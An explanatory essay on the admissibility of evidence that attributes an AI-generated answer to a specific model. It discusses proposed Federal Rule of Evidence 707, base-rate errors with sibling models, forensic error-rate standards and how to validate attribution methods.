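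Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if nobody testifies as an expert. A retailer's employee might run a tool such as modelDNA, print the result and present it in court without knowing how the tool works. Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces a similar example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which a police officer testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin considers the existing rules adequate for most AI evidence but sees a gap here.

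Proposed Rule 707 would fill it by requiring such output to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. The proposal is stalled:

- The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, published it for comment in August 2025.
- In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but took no further action. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the result.
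- In June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Standing Committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study.
- LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October on whether the rule is necessary.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole rulemaking effort.

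The draft is not law, but its explanatory note contains useful questions for any judge assessing a match. Furman lists three: whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether someone other than the developer has evaluated it, and whether others can reproduce the result.

Missing logs have different consequences in US federal courts than under the EU Directive. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for litigation. The judge can order measures to repair the disadvantage to the other party, but must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records before telling the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. The rule would not normally apply to a host that never recorded which adapter answered.

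### What a match proves

Suppose an expert tests a harmful answer against 1,000 siblings of Alder, one of which wrote it. The test always recognises the true source and has a false positive rate of 1%. On average it will flag the true source and about ten of the 999 others. If nothing else distinguishes the siblings, the chance that any particular match is right is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 999 \times 0.01} \approx 9\%$$

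A juror could easily mistake a 1% false positive rate for 99% certainty that the match is correct. This error, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is common in criminal trials.

The same test can be persuasive in a case with few possible sources. If reliable billing records narrow the sources to three equally likely siblings, a match with one of them is right about 98% of the time, since $1/(1 + 2 \times 0.01) \approx 0.98$. The test multiplies the odds by 100 in both cases. An expert who reports only the match leaves out the most important figure, the number of siblings that could have been the source.

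A civil claimant usually has to prove that their claim is more likely true than not. With 1,000 equally likely siblings, a match meets that standard only if the false positive rate is below about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, researchers would need around 3,000 independent comparisons with wrong siblings, none of which produced a match. The main test of modelDNA had only 107 wrong pairings.

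The false-match rate can also be much higher among the true source's close relatives than the average rate. Suppose the test wrongly flags six of the true source's ten nearest relatives and only four of the other 989 siblings. The overall rate is still 1%, but most of the false matches resemble the true source in other ways, and may have the same developer, the same customers and similar release dates. Evidence that appears to confirm the match, such as proof that the retailer buys its models from that developer, would then fit the wrong models just as well.

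### What forensic science would ask for

Fingerprint examiners have faced the same problem. The larger a database is, the more likely it is to contain someone whose print closely resembles the one from the scene. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, a search of the FBI's huge database returned such a print, and FBI examiners declared a match with Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack.

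Sibling models are comparable to what fingerprint researchers call close non-matches, which are very similar prints from different people. Koehler and Liu, in *Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches* (2021), report on a proficiency test of 125 fingerprint agencies in China that included two such pairs. The false positive rates for these pairs were 15.9% and 28.1%, far higher than in the best-known studies of fingerprint accuracy.

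In a 2016 report, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued that a forensic method needs error rates measured in realistic tests before courts can rely on it, and that examiners should report those rates with their statistical uncertainty. In a 2015 guideline, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes asks examiners to report a likelihood ratio rather than the probability that a suspect is the source, since that probability also depends on other evidence. On its example verbal scale, a ratio between 2 and 10 is "weak support". The 400-token drain answer has an expected ratio of 1.5 between siblings 0.001 nats per token apart, which is below that range.

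| Forensic requirement | What the model studies supply |
|---|---|
| Measured error rates | Many, but mostly across families, as with LLMPrint. |
| Tests on close non-matches | A few, with weak results, such as the Llama adapter experiment and LineagePrint's tests within a family. |
| Likelihood ratios | Available if the examiner has token probabilities or knows how often each model gives each answer. Most classifiers return a name or a score. |
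| Tests by independent researchers | Rare. Chen, Shang and Liu's check of the attention-curve method is one. |

A classifier's score is not a likelihood ratio, even if it looks like a probability. To convert the score into a likelihood ratio, an examiner has to find out how often the true source gets a score that high and how often the wrong siblings do.

### Whether to admit a match as corroboration

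Much ordinary evidence is weak by itself, but a court can combine it. In the version of the drain case without logs, billing records gave Alder-Legal a 10% chance of being the source. If an independent test then favoured Alder-Legal over each of the others by 100 to 1, that chance would rise to 92%, though neither piece of evidence would be enough alone. Excluding the test would also benefit the host, which created the uncertainty by not keeping logs. Matching can also clear a defendant, as when the weights show that a file can't have come from the defendant's model.

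However, a jury may give a technical result more weight than it deserves, and a judge can exclude evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. A party could also try several attribution methods and thresholds, then present only the combination that matched. An opponent without access to the models would struggle to expose this. Calling the match "corroboration" doesn't correct an error in the figure behind it. In the drain case, if a ratio claimed to be 100 to 1 were really 2 to 1, the probability for Alder-Legal would be 18%, not 92%.

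The objection about error rates is the most serious, but an expert with access to the siblings can address it by testing the method on them. The expert could have Alder-Service, Alder-Code and Alder-Legal each write 1,000 answers to similar questions under the retailer's system prompt, then give the examiner the answers without labels. If the method attributes 900 of Alder-Legal's answers and 30 of Alder-Service's to Alder-Legal, a match to Alder-Legal favours it over Alder-Service by 30 to 1. That figure comes from the models in dispute, and the other side can repeat the test. An expert who has tested the method only on unrelated models has no comparable figure, and a judge would have good reason to exclude the match.
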